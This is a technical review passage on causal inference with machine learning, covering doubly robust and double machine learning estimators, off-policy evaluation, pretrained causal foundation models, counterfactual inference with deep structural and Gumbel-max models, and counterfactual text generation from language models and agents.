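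More generally, the error in the final estimate depends on the product of the errors in the outcome model and the weights. If the outcome model is off by 10 percentage points and the weights are off by 10%, the estimated recovery rate is off by at most about 1 point. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for large samples, which is that the product has to shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of records. Two flexible models can meet this condition together even if each learns fairly slowly.

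This matters for machine learning because a model built for prediction accepts some bias in exchange for less variance, and the bias carries over into the estimated effect. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues introduced double machine learning in 2018 to deal with this. A common version works as follows:

1. Split the records into several parts.
2. For each part, train two models on the other parts. One predicts the outcome from the characteristics, and the other predicts the action.
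3. Subtract both predictions from what happened, leaving the part of the outcome and the part of the action that the characteristics do not explain.
4. Fit a line through these leftovers. Its slope is the estimated effect.

In the example, 10% of mild cases get the drug, and 63% of all mild cases recover, compared with 90% of the treated ones. A treated mild case therefore has a leftover action of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and an average leftover outcome of 0.9 − 0.63 = 0.27. The ratio of outcome to action is 0.27/0.9 = 0.3, and it is the same in the other three groups. Splitting the records keeps a model from memorizing the outcomes it will later predict. If the effect differs between people, this version gives a weighted average, with the most weight on people whose treatment was hardest to predict. The doubly robust formula with the same splitting gives the plain average.

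None of these methods protects against an unmeasured confounder. A doubly robust estimator can still be accurate when one of its two models is wrong, but a hidden cause of both the action and the outcome makes both models wrong for estimating the effect, however well they predict.

### Evaluating a new policy from old logs

A system that recommends treatments or news articles already follows some policy, and its designers may want to know how a different policy would perform before they deploy it. Estimating this from the old policy's logs is called off-policy evaluation, and weighting does the job with a small change. Each record gets the weight

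w = (probability that the new policy takes the logged action) / (probability that the old policy took it)

and the weighted average of the outcomes estimates the average outcome, or reward, under the new policy.

Suppose a hospital considers giving the drug to every severe case and tossing a coin for each mild case. Treated mild cases get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, untreated mild cases 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, treated severe cases 1/0.9 = 1.11 and untreated severe cases 0. The weighted recoveries are 225, 150, 250 and 0, which add up to 625 out of 1,000, compared with 550 under the doctors' own choices.

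Software logs can be better evidence than medical records for estimating an average effect. If the old policy picked actions at random and recorded the probabilities and everything it used to set them, the designers know the weights exactly and no hidden factor influenced the choice. They still need overlap, because weighting cannot recover the outcome of an action that the old policy never took.

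Decisions that come in sequence are harder. The weight for a whole sequence is the product of the ratios at every step:

w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_H

Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a fair coin at each step, and the new policy always takes the first action. At each step, the ratio is 2 if the logged action is the first one and 0 otherwise. After 10 steps, only one sequence in 1,024 has a weight above zero, and its weight is 1,024. The weights still average 1, so the estimate is right on average, but the variance of the weights after H steps is 2^H − 1, and nearly all the logged sequences contribute nothing to the estimate. After 20 steps, only about one sequence in a million has a weight above zero.

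Small differences between policies also compound over many steps. If the new policy takes the first action 60% of the time instead of 50%, the ratio at each step is 1.2 or 0.8, and its square averages 1.04. Over 100 steps, the squared weight averages 1.04 to the power of 100, or about 50, so an estimate from the log is roughly as precise as one from a fiftieth as many sequences collected under the new policy.

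Several methods can reduce the variance. A reward at step 3 cannot depend on later actions, so its weight needs only the first three ratios. Capping very large weights also lowers the variance but introduces bias. A doubly robust version predicts future rewards with a model and applies the weights only to the model's errors, which helps more when those errors are small. But if the two policies keep choosing different actions over a long sequence, the log contains little evidence about what would happen under the new one.

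### Networks pretrained on simulated causal models

All of these methods require someone to choose and train models for each new dataset. A causal foundation model is a neural network that developers train once, on a very large number of simulated datasets. Users can then apply it to new data without retraining. The user gives it a whole dataset and asks about a person and an action, and the network outputs a probability distribution for the answer. It learns the problem from the records in its input, much as a language model learns a task from examples in a prompt. The design comes from prior-data fitted networks such as TabPFN, which make ordinary predictions from tables.

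As Stith and colleagues describe it, each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a random structural causal model, including its graph, its equations and the distribution of its background factors.
2. Generate a dataset from it without intervening, as if someone had merely kept records.
3. Replace the equation for the action with a fixed value and generate the outcomes that follow.
4. Show the network the records, ask it for an outcome or effect from step 3, and adjust its weights to make the true answer more probable.

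Real records could not replace the simulation, because they lack the correct answers for the action that a person did not receive.

If D is the dataset and M a causal model, the training pushes the network's output toward

P(y | do(x), z, D) = ∫ P(y | do(x), z, M) P(M | D) dM

This approach averages the predictions of all the causal models that the simulator can produce. A model gets more weight the better it fits the data and the more often the simulator produces it. The simulator therefore serves as a Bayesian prior, which specifies how plausible each causal model is before anyone has seen the data.

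The main networks differ in what their simulators can produce. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a broad range of causal graphs, including some with hidden confounders where the effect is not identifiable, and does not require the user to supply a graph. When the effect is not identifiable, the network is supposed to report wide uncertainty. *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a treatment and an outcome that have a linear relationship with normally distributed noise, where the data cannot show which one causes the other. A network of this kind splits its answer evenly between two possibilities: the treatment affects the outcome, or the outcome causes the treatment, so intervening on the treatment does not change the outcome.

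Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six kinds of simulated causal structure, with 100 datasets each. It estimated effects better than common estimators and about as well as a method that had the true causal graph. A similar network, trained on the same simulated models but without interventions, did much worse at predicting the results of actions, so Do-PFN had learned more than correlations. Robertson and colleagues caution that its performance elsewhere depends on how well the simulator captures real causal complexity.

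CausalFM, introduced in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025), takes the opposite approach and trains a separate network for each of three settings in which the effect is identifiable. The first assumes that the records include all confounders, and the second assumes the front-door structure. The third assumes an instrumental variable, which influences the action but affects the outcome only through it, and also restricts the form of the outcome equation. The user has to know which setting applies. Ma and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, if the training simulator also produces models that violate the identifying assumptions, the estimates are not guaranteed to approach the true effect even with unlimited data.

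This is a serious objection to Do-PFN if the user has good reason to believe one of those assumptions, because the network then spreads its answer over possibilities the user could have ruled out. Without such a reason, a wide answer may be right, and CausalFM's narrower answer would be unjustified.

As a compromise, *Use What You Know* lets the user state, for each pair of variables, that one is a direct or indirect cause of the other, that it is not, or that the relationship is unknown. The timing of measurements often settles some of these relationships, since later events cannot cause earlier ones. Reuter and colleagues assume that there are no hidden variables, an assumption Do-PFN does not make. On three of four datasets with real characteristics and simulated outcomes, supplying correct partial knowledge reduced the error in the estimated average effect, on one of them from 46% to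 17% of the true effect. On the fourth, where the treated and untreated groups were very unequal in size, the error rose from 98% to 109%. Stating a wrong causal direction harmed the estimates much more than leaving it unknown.

### Training on both outcomes of the same person

A simulator can generate both potential outcomes for a simulated person, but Do-PFN and most similar networks train on only one of them. In *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train on both outcomes together, generated from the same background factors.

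The benefit comes from noise that the two outcomes share. If they have variances σ₁² and σ₀² and correlation ρ, their difference has variance

σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

If both outcomes have variance 1, their difference has variance 2 when they are independent but only 0.4 when their correlation is 0.8. The average effect does not depend on the correlation, but a network trained on both outcomes can learn it from less noisy examples. The network can also give a distribution for the effect on an individual without assuming that the outcomes are independent.

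Danisman and colleagues retrained three existing networks in this way and tested them on RealCause, a set of partly simulated benchmarks. Do-PFN's average error in estimating the average effect fell from 89% to 31%. The *Use What You Know* network's error fell from 76% to 48% when it was given no causal information, but did not improve significantly on average when it was given some. CausalPFN, whose simulator always satisfies the assumption of no unmeasured confounders, did not improve significantly either. Do-PFN improved even though RealCause generates the two outcomes independently, so the test data contained no correlation for it to use.

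The networks also predicted one twin's outcome from the other's in a dataset of real births, with the second twin standing in for the counterfactual. Joint training reduced the squared error by 22% to 48% compared with networks that used guessed values for the correlation. Those networks did as well only if the guessed values were mostly near the 0.5 to 0.7 that other researchers have reported.

However, even a perfect trial does not determine ρ. In the earlier trial where half the patients recovered in each arm, ρ is 1 under the no-effect model and −1 under the mixed-effect model. Data can help a jointly trained network rule out simulated models that fit badly, but these two fit equally well, so the network's estimate of ρ would depend on how often its simulator produces each kind.

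### How well the pretrained networks perform

Stith and colleagues compared three networks with older methods on data derived from a study of a job-training program in the United States. The data combine participants with people from one of two national surveys, CPS or PSID. A generative model fitted to the real data produces the outcomes, so the true effects are known, and by construction there are no unmeasured confounders. For each model that an older method needed, an automated search ran for up to 15 minutes. The table shows the average error over ten simulated versions, as a percentage of the true average effect. A method that always estimated no effect would have an error of 100%.

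| Method | Error, CPS | Error, PSID | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| Separate outcome models | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Single outcome model | 97% | 71% | 15 minutes |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 15% | 8% | not reported |
| Double machine learning | 34% | 29% | 30 minutes |
| Doubly robust learner | 89% | 64% | 30 minutes |

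CausalPFN was competitive with the best older methods and about a hundred times faster than most of them. Do-PFN and CausalFM found only a small part of the effect. The doubly robust learner also did badly, although its theory is the most reassuring. Its guarantee covers errors in one of its two models, but not the extreme weights that can arise when few people received one of the actions. Such weights are a plausible explanation for its poor result here.

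Ma and colleagues had used the same job-training study with outcomes they simulated themselves, and measured the error in conditional effects. CausalFM had the lowest error (0.478), followed by Do-PFN (0.482) and CausalPFN (0.528). The order depends heavily on who simulates the outcomes and how, so neither ranking is much help in predicting how the methods would rank on a new dataset.

Mourao and colleagues, in March 2026, asked whether the networks' stated uncertainty can be trusted. They built two simulations from medical records. One concerned whether cutting a muscle during a procedure on the bile and pancreatic ducts affects the risk of pancreatitis, and the other whether chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery affects death or recurrence within five years. The true effects were about 6 and 10 percentage points. All variables were binary, every confounder was in the data, and overlap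 held. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of three sample sizes and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true effect. These are the results with 1,000 patients, with the average error in percentage points in brackets:

| Method | Pancreatitis | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single outcome model | 94.5% (0.7) | 95.4% (0.4) |
| Logistic regression, weighting | 94.7% (0.5) | 75.1% (8.2) |
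| TabPFN, single outcome model | 88.1% (2.6) | 86.4% (3.6) |
| TabPFN, separate outcome models | 93.7% (1.2) | 91.5% (1.1) |
| TabPFN, weighting | 95.2% (0.3) | 91.1% (1.6) |
| CausalPFN | 54.3% (3.1) | 67.6% (2.0) |

CausalPFN took at most 10 seconds, while the TabPFN methods took up to four and a half hours, largely because they recomputed the estimate 599 times to get an interval. But CausalPFN's intervals missed the true effect far too often. In the pancreatitis data, they contained it 76% of the time with 200 patients and 54% with 1,000, because the intervals narrowed while the average error stayed at about 3 points, half of the true effect. Stith and colleagues note that it is unclear whether Mourao's team first applied CausalPFN's calibration step. Calibration might have widened the intervals enough, but skipping it would not explain why the estimates failed to improve with more data.

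### What the simulator assumes

Melnychuk and colleagues argue that some errors persist even with more data because the priors of existing networks can favor causal models with almost no confounding. This can happen unintentionally. If a simulator independently draws the rules for who gets treated and who recovers, the characteristics that drive treatment often have little to do with those that drive recovery. A network trained on such data learns a prior that favors little confounding, so its estimates stay too close to the raw comparison between treated and untreated people. Reuter and colleagues found something similar in their own simulator, where intervening on a variable and merely observing it gave surprisingly similar answers.

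As a remedy, Melnychuk and colleagues propose applying the correction term from the doubly robust formula to the network's output. In their experiments, this made the uncertainty about the average effect match that of the standard doubly robust estimator as the amount of data grew. The correction requires estimating each person's probability of treatment, a step that pretraining was supposed to make unnecessary.

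CausalPFN and CausalFM openly state the assumption about confounders. *Causal Foundation Models with Continuous Treatments* (2026), which extends the approach to doses, builds both that assumption and overlap into its simulator. Training worked less well when the simulator did not enforce overlap. Users cannot easily see the quantitative assumptions, such as how strong confounding usually is or how large effects tend to be. These are in the simulator's code, but a doctor could not work them out from the code or judge whether they suit a particular hospital. Stith and colleagues report that nobody has yet published research on the quality of these priors.

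Older methods have quantitative assumptions too. Logistic regression without interactions assumes a simple form for how characteristics combine, and in the breast cancer simulation that assumption made the weighted estimate worse than CausalPFN's. But an analyst can identify it, add the missing interactions and see whether the answer changes, while changing a simulator's assumptions generally means training the network again.

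Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, tested how much the networks' performance depends on which variables are observed. They simulated a causal system once, then gave each method different sets of variables from it: the confounder, a variable on the path from action to outcome, an instrument, or noisy measurements of the confounder. The true effect stayed the same, and each set was enough to identify it under the benchmark's assumptions. No causal foundation model was consistently best, and the rankings varied considerably between sets. Some estimates also changed when a change to the system didn't alter the true effect, or didn't change correctly when it did.

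Jung and colleagues also tried using a pretrained network, TabPFN, only for prediction. The analyst chooses the identification formula, and TabPFN estimates the quantities in it. This approach was competitive with the causal foundation models and beat several of them. It also keeps the analyst's causal assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them.

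## Computing what would have happened in a single case

For the blood-pressure patient, abduction meant subtracting the drug's effect from the fall of 28 on 4 mg, which left 8 for the background factor. No equation that simple describes a brain scan or a page of text. Neural networks can learn the equations from data, but answering a question about a single case also requires inferring the background factors from what happened. Most methods for estimating average effects don't include this step.

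### Networks that work backwards

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) starts from a causal graph that the user supplies and replaces each equation with a neural network. For single numbers, such as a person's brain volume, it uses normalizing flows, which consist entirely of invertible steps, so running the network in reverse gives the background factor exactly.

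Invertible networks require a lot of computation for images, so a variational autoencoder replaces them there. Its encoder network compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. The rebuilt image lacks fine detail. The code and the missing detail, which is the difference between the original and rebuilt images, together serve as the background factors.

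1. Abduction: the encoder infers the code z from the image x and its causes. Subtracting the decoder's output, μ(z, old causes), from x leaves the detail.
2. Action: set one cause to a new value and update the variables that depend on it.
3. Prediction: run the decoder with the same code and the new causes, then add the detail back.

In their experiments, the three steps reduce to one line:

new image = x + μ(z, new causes) − μ(z, old causes)

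Pawlowski and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that they had altered so that thicker strokes were also brighter. Because they had written the rule, they could compute how each digit would have looked with strokes 2 units thicker. Their full model, with an arrow from thickness to brightness, had an average error of 17.6 per pixel, on a scale that runs to 255. A model without that arrow made the strokes thicker but no brighter, and its error was 31.8. A third model, in which neither variable affected the image, left the digits unchanged and had an error of 41.6.

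The model without the arrow nevertheless scored better overall on fit to the data than the full model (−5,526 against −5,693, where higher is better). Someone choosing between them by that score would have picked the one with nearly twice the counterfactual error.

The same team trained a model on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health database. Raising a person's age in the model slightly enlarged the fluid-filled cavities and shrank the brain, while the folds of the cortex stayed in place. This looks plausible but can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe the same brain at another age on the same day. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest using a second scan from a few years later as an approximation. Their method assumes no hidden confounders and requires a complete record of every variable. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023)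 uses much deeper autoencoders for the same kinds of images and adds categorical variables, such as which digit an image shows.

### When the recovered factors are right

A network can fit the data perfectly, be invertible and still give the wrong counterfactual. In the blood-pressure model, Y = 5X + U_Y, suppose that the distribution of U_Y is symmetric around zero. A second model is the same at 4 mg but has Y = 30 − U_Y at 6 mg. Both models are invertible and predict the same distribution of results at each dose. For the patient whose factor is 8, however, the first predicts a fall of 38 on 6 mg and the second a fall of 22, because in the second model a patient who responds unusually well to 4 mg responds unusually badly to 6 mg.

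Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, show which further assumptions are enough to determine counterfactuals. They call a mechanism bijective if, for fixed values of the causes, each value of the background factor produces a different outcome and every outcome comes from some value of the factor. They prove that two bijective mechanisms give the same counterfactuals exactly when their background factors are relabelings of each other, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A network therefore needs to recover only a relabeling of the true factor, as long as the relabeling is the same for every value of the causes.

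Their simplest theorem applies when the outcome is a single number and its background factor is independent of the outcome's other causes. It also assumes that a higher factor always raises the outcome, or always lowers it, whatever the action. Each patient then keeps the same rank at every dose. Someone whose blood pressure fell more than that of 90% of patients on 4 mg would also have had a larger fall than 90% of patients on 6 mg. This rules out the flipped model and makes it possible to decide between the earlier answers of 38 and 42 using a trial of both doses.

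Two other theorems allow hidden confounders:

- With an instrumental variable, the outcome must still rise or fall steadily with the factor. The instrument must also take at least as many values as the action and influence it strongly.
- With recorded variables that account for all the confounding, the outcome can have several dimensions. Those variables must vary enough with the background factor, and the mechanism must meet some conditions on its derivatives.

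To train the network, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues sample artificial background factors that already have the required independence and adjust the network until its outputs match the data. In one test, the hidden factors were the width and height of an ellipse, the action was an angle, and the outcome was the point on the ellipse at that angle. Given one point, the network predicted the rest of the ellipse with an average error of 1%, compared with more than 6,500% for two networks that did not use the causal structure.

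A more practical test used video streaming. A player chooses the quality of each few seconds of video, and engineers want to know what the download speed would have been at a different quality. The hidden factor is the capacity of the network connection. Standard simulators replay the recorded speed as if quality did not affect it. The new method's squared error was 10% of the standard simulator's with an instrument, and 4% with data from randomly chosen qualities. The ranking assumption is easy to defend here because more capacity gives a faster download at any quality. It is harder to defend for patients, who may differ in how their bodies handle different doses.

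### Searching for a second answer

Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022), in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, check whether a question has a single answer by trying to train two models that fit the same data but give different answers. The user supplies a causal graph, which may include hidden confounders. Each equation in a model is a neural network that takes random numbers as its background factors, and variables with a hidden common cause share some of those numbers.

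The method then trains two copies of the whole model. Both must reproduce the available data, but one makes the answer as low as possible and the other makes it as high as possible. If the two answers agree, the method returns that value. Otherwise, it reports that the data do not determine the answer. For the patient who took the drug and died in the 50% trial, perfectly trained copies would give probabilities of 0 and 1 that the drug caused the death.

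Xia and colleagues prove that this test is always right for variables with finitely many values, given unlimited data and perfect training. In practice, training may fail to find the disagreeing pair, and the method would then report an unjustified answer. They compared two versions of the method on 32 combinations of questions, graphs and data. One was trained by maximum likelihood, and the other as a generative adversarial network, in which a second network is trained to tell real data from generated data. The maximum-likelihood version was slightly better at recognizing questions that had an answer but much worse at recognizing those that did not, and the adversarial version was more accurate overall. Where an answer existed, the adversarial version's error fell below 0.05 with enough data. Almost all the variables in these tests were binary, so the results give little evidence of how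 often the search would fail on images or long medical histories.

### CAFE and unknown causal graphs

All of these methods need a causal graph, which users often do not have. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) removes that requirement by pretraining a network on simulated causal models, as is done for the causal foundation models that estimate average effects. The network's input includes one individual's full record, with the outcome that actually occurred, and it outputs a probability distribution for what that individual's outcome would have been under another action.

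During training, the simulator generates each individual's actual and counterfactual outcomes from the same background factors. Its models all have additive noise and no hidden variables. Additive noise means that the background factor is added to the effect of the causes, as in Y = 5X + U_Y. Han and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, and some technical conditions, the graph and the exact distribution of the data together determine every individual's counterfactual outcome, so if the distribution is known, any uncertainty about that outcome comes from uncertainty about the graph.

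A test of whether CAFE reports this uncertainty correctly used three variables, T, X and Y, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. Six causal graphs, one for each ordering of the variables, fit such data equally well. Three of the graphs imply that raising T by 6 in a particular case would have left Y unchanged, two imply that Y would have risen by 3, and one implies a rise of 2. The six graphs were equally likely in advance, so the correct probabilities for these outcomes are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. CAFE's output moved closer to these probabilities as its data grew, and the error in its average prediction fell from 0.46 with 50 records to 0.09 with 1,000. More data could not reduce the uncertainty itself, and the weights on the graphs come from the simulator.

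CAFE had the lowest error on six of the seven simulated datasets where the data do determine the graph. The margin was sometimes small. On one dataset its error was 1.20, compared with 1.37 for assuming that the action changed nothing. Han and colleagues also used two simulators that break CAFE's assumptions. One represents a factory that presses valves into place, and is used to predict whether a valve would have passed inspection with a different force. The other predicts how harvesting grapes earlier or later would have changed them.

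| Question | Assume no change | Best older method | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve passes, force of 15,000 (accuracy) | 92.9% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| Valve passes, force of 30,000 (accuracy) | 12.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Sugar in grapes (error) | 6.8% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Acidity of grapes (error) | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

These are good results for a method that works without a graph. In a larger version of the factory, CAFE took 0.12 seconds, while the other method that reached 100% took about 48,000 seconds. But additive noise is a strong assumption about individuals. Under it, Han and colleagues would have to answer 38 for the blood-pressure patient, even if the right answer is 42.

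### Outcomes that fall into categories

Additive noise and ranks make little sense when the outcomes are categories, such as which word comes next. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, illustrate the difficulty using an example with four possible outcomes. The outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under action A, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under action B. Someone took action A and got outcome 2, and the task is to work out what would have happened under B.

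One way to produce these probabilities is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into a segment for each outcome, as long as its probability, and draw a random point U. The order of the segments is arbitrary. These are the segments for two different orders:

| Order | Action | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | A | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
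| 1, 2, 3, 4 | B | none | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | A | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.7–1 | 0.5–0.7 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | B | none | 0–0.25 | 0.75–1 | 0.25–0.75 |

In both orders, outcome 2 under action A means that U was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under action B, the same U gives outcome 3 in the first order and outcome 4 in the second. Both mechanisms match every probability, so no experiment can tell them apart.

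The first answer seems odd. Switching from A to B leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged and makes outcome 3 less likely, so why would it turn a 2 into a 3? Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that excludes this, called counterfactual stability. Let p be the probabilities under the actual action and p′ those under the alternative. If outcome i occurred, the counterfactual outcome can be a different one, j, only if

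p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

In other words, the alternative action must multiply the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. In the example, the ratios for the four outcomes are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5, so the counterfactual outcome can be 2 or 4, but not 1 or 3. When there are only two possible actions and two possible outcomes, stability implies monotonicity.

The Gumbel-max model is a mechanism that always satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome j its own random number, g_j = −log(−log u_j), where u_j is uniform between 0 and 1. Numbers produced this way follow the Gumbel distribution. The outcome is whichever j has the highest score:

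log p_j + g_j

This selects each outcome j with probability p_j. For the counterfactual, the g_j stay the same and p′ replaces p, so the score of outcome j changes by log(p′_j / p_j). If outcome i had the highest score and its score rises by at least as much as that of j, then j cannot overtake it, a property called counterfactual stability.

Abduction is harder here because the observed outcome shows only which score was highest. The simplest approach is to draw many sets of Gumbel numbers, discard those that would have produced a different outcome, and use the rest. Oberst and Sontag also give a faster method, which draws the highest score first and then draws the others from distributions cut off at that value.

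For this example, we can find the answer exactly. Outcome 2 has the highest score under both actions with probability

1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠2} max(p_j/p₂, p′_j/p′₂)) = 1 / (1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2) ≈ 0.19

Dividing by 0.25, the probability of outcome 2 under action A, gives about 0.77. So under the Gumbel-max model, the outcome would still have been 2 with probability 77%, and would have been 4 with probability 23%.

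### Reviewing decisions about simulated patients

Oberst and Sontag used the model to look for flaws in a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their simulator has four vital signs and three treatments. Patients go home once all their vital signs are normal and treatment has stopped. They die if three or more vital signs are abnormal at once. A fifth of patients have diabetes, which makes their glucose levels fluctuate.

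They generated 1,000 patient histories with a near-optimal policy that took a random alternative action 5% of the time. Then they removed glucose and diabetes from the records, fitted a model of how patients change from step to step, and computed the best policy according to that model. Weighting the old records and simulating new patients with the fitted model both suggested that the new policy was better than the old one. When they ran the new policy in the original simulator, it was much worse.

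Averaging over counterfactual histories gave the same overestimate of the new policy's reward, as expected, because Oberst and Sontag prove that this average equals the policy's ordinary predicted reward. The counterfactuals were useful for examining individual patients. In about 10% of the histories, the patient had died but the model predicted that they would most likely have been discharged under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The fitted model did not include glucose, and in its data, stopping treatment when the other three vital signs were normal usually led to discharge.

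The counterfactuals were therefore wrong about this patient but still useful, because they helped a reviewer decide where to look. A hospital could use them this way without believing them, but could not use them to decide which deaths were avoidable. The proof about averages holds for any mechanism that matches the model's probabilities, so choosing Gumbel-max over another such mechanism changes which patients appear to benefit but not the expected total.

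### Other mechanisms, other answers

Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish the Gumbel-max model from any other mechanism with the same probabilities. They argue for it on the grounds that stability matches people's intuitions about cause and effect. But stability is not enough to establish the figure of 77%. In the four-outcome example, the order 1, 2, 4, 3 satisfies stability and always turns outcome 2 into outcome 4. Another mechanism, which also satisfies stability and matches all the probabilities, leaves every case of outcome 2 unchanged and moves only cases of outcomes 1 and 3 to outcome 4. Someone who accepts stability can therefore give any answer from 0% to 100% for the chance that the outcome would still have been 2.

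The intuition itself is also open to doubt. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) cites Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal's argument that stability needs support from knowledge of the particular application. Haugh and Singal also found cases where stability permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues (2021) define a family of mechanisms that includes Gumbel-max and train it to estimate counterfactual effects with the lowest variance. Such estimates need fewer samples, but their low variance is not evidence that the learned mechanism is the real one.

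A more cautious approach is to compute the range of answers that different mechanisms allow. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) does this for a breast cancer model in which the patient's condition changes over time and is partly hidden. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also computes bounds, and treats stability as an optional assumption for cases where the range would otherwise be too wide to be useful. Its second optional assumption is that observing an outcome never makes that outcome less likely in the counterfactual, and never raises the probability of an outcome that could have occurred but did not. In the four-outcome example, this means outcome 4 has at most its ordinary probability of 50%. Since stability rules out outcomes 1 and 3, the chance that the outcome would still have been 2 is at least 50%.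 The range from 50% to 100% represents the uncertainty better than the single figure of 77%, although it too depends on assumptions that nobody can test.

### Replaying a language model's random choices

A language model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. Changing an early word and rerunning the model from there does not show how the original text would have continued with that word, because the new random choices also change the text.

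Chatzi and colleagues choose tokens with the Gumbel-max method and store the state of the random number generator at each step. To get a counterfactual, they change the prompt or an earlier token and run the model again with the same random numbers, which takes almost no extra computation. Because the software chooses tokens this way, abduction is exact, and the otherwise untestable assumption about how the system works is known to be true.

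Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure island and ends up alone. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve and had the model continue the story from there. With new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original random numbers, the next sentence was identical and the one after it began the same way, but the wording then diverged, and Maeve used a wish to bring back a lost love, which gave the story a happy ending. In a larger test on Llama and a second model, using 2,000 prompts with two changes each, the texts stayed closer to the originals when the random numbers were the same.

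The researchers also had Llama invent census records and then changed each person's sex. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. Comparing the median incomes of the invented men and women would have missed this, because the medians were identical. The finding concerns only what Llama would have written, and is based on just 114 invented people.

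The random numbers used to generate existing text are usually lost. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) infer plausible values from the text and use them to study how a given sentence would have read if the model had been changed before writing it. They found that edits meant to affect one thing, such as how the model handles gender, also altered unrelated text.

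This method again requires an assumption about the mechanism. If the original software picked tokens by dividing a line into segments, replaying Gumbel numbers would not show what it would have written. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms are possible. They defend theirs because it is simple and because a related model of human choice, proposed by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, has long been in use. Their choice is a reasonable convention for comparing edits, but these reasons are not evidence of how the software produced a particular sentence.

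*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the replay method to student writing and adds a setting for how strongly the recovered random numbers influence the new text. Users can therefore adjust how similar the new text is to the original, which makes that similarity weak evidence of what would have been written otherwise.

### Agents and their environments

When a language model acts as an agent, the outcome depends on more than its own random choices. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, January 2026) studies an agent that configures a 5G base station. An operator describes what they want, the agent sends commands to the network, and the agent then reports the resulting speeds and delays. Afterwards, the operator may ask what the report would have been if they had given a different instruction.

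The agent's random numbers are on record, but the network's background factors, such as signal conditions and bursts of traffic, are not. Farzaneh and colleagues infer them with a simulator. They run it many times with known factors and train a neural network to estimate the factors from the commands and the results. The counterfactual then takes three steps:

1. Rerun the agent on the new instruction with its old random numbers to get the new commands.
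2. Run the simulator on those commands with the estimated factors.
3. Have the agent write its report on the simulated results, again with its old random numbers.

They compared the replay method with giving the new instruction to the real system in a fresh run. In 100 test cases, GPT-4 judged which report was closest to the true counterfactual. It picked the replay method's report 92 times, the real system's fresh run 8 times, and a fresh run in the simulator 0 times. The replay method's predicted network speeds had a peak correlation of 0.93 with the true ones, compared with 0.78 for the fresh run on the real system. A fresh run better predicts what the new instruction would do next time, but it happens under different signal conditions and traffic than the original run did.

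Because the inferred factors are uncertain, Farzaneh and colleagues can also draw them several times and return a set of possible reports. They use past cases with known answers to decide how many reports to generate and which to keep, so that the set has a chosen probability of containing at least one accurate report. They had known answers only because their "real" network was a detailed emulator, which they could rerun with the same random seed. An operator of a physical network cannot replay the same minute of traffic and radio interference, and so has no true counterfactuals for calibrating the guarantee.

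## Predicting sequences of actions with learned world models

A robot tidying a kitchen has to choose hundreds of movements in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. To compare such sequences before acting, many systems use a world model, which predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. Feeding each predicted state back into the model with the next action produces a simulated sequence, called a rollout.

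### Planning with a world model

A world model learns from recordings of what an agent saw and did. Training adjusts the model until it predicts each new observation well from the earlier observations and the action. Camera images contain a lot of detail that is irrelevant to the task, such as the grain of a table, so many models compress each image into a list of numbers, called features, and predict the next features instead of the next pixels. This also makes planning faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that one such model takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes when planning with generated pixels.

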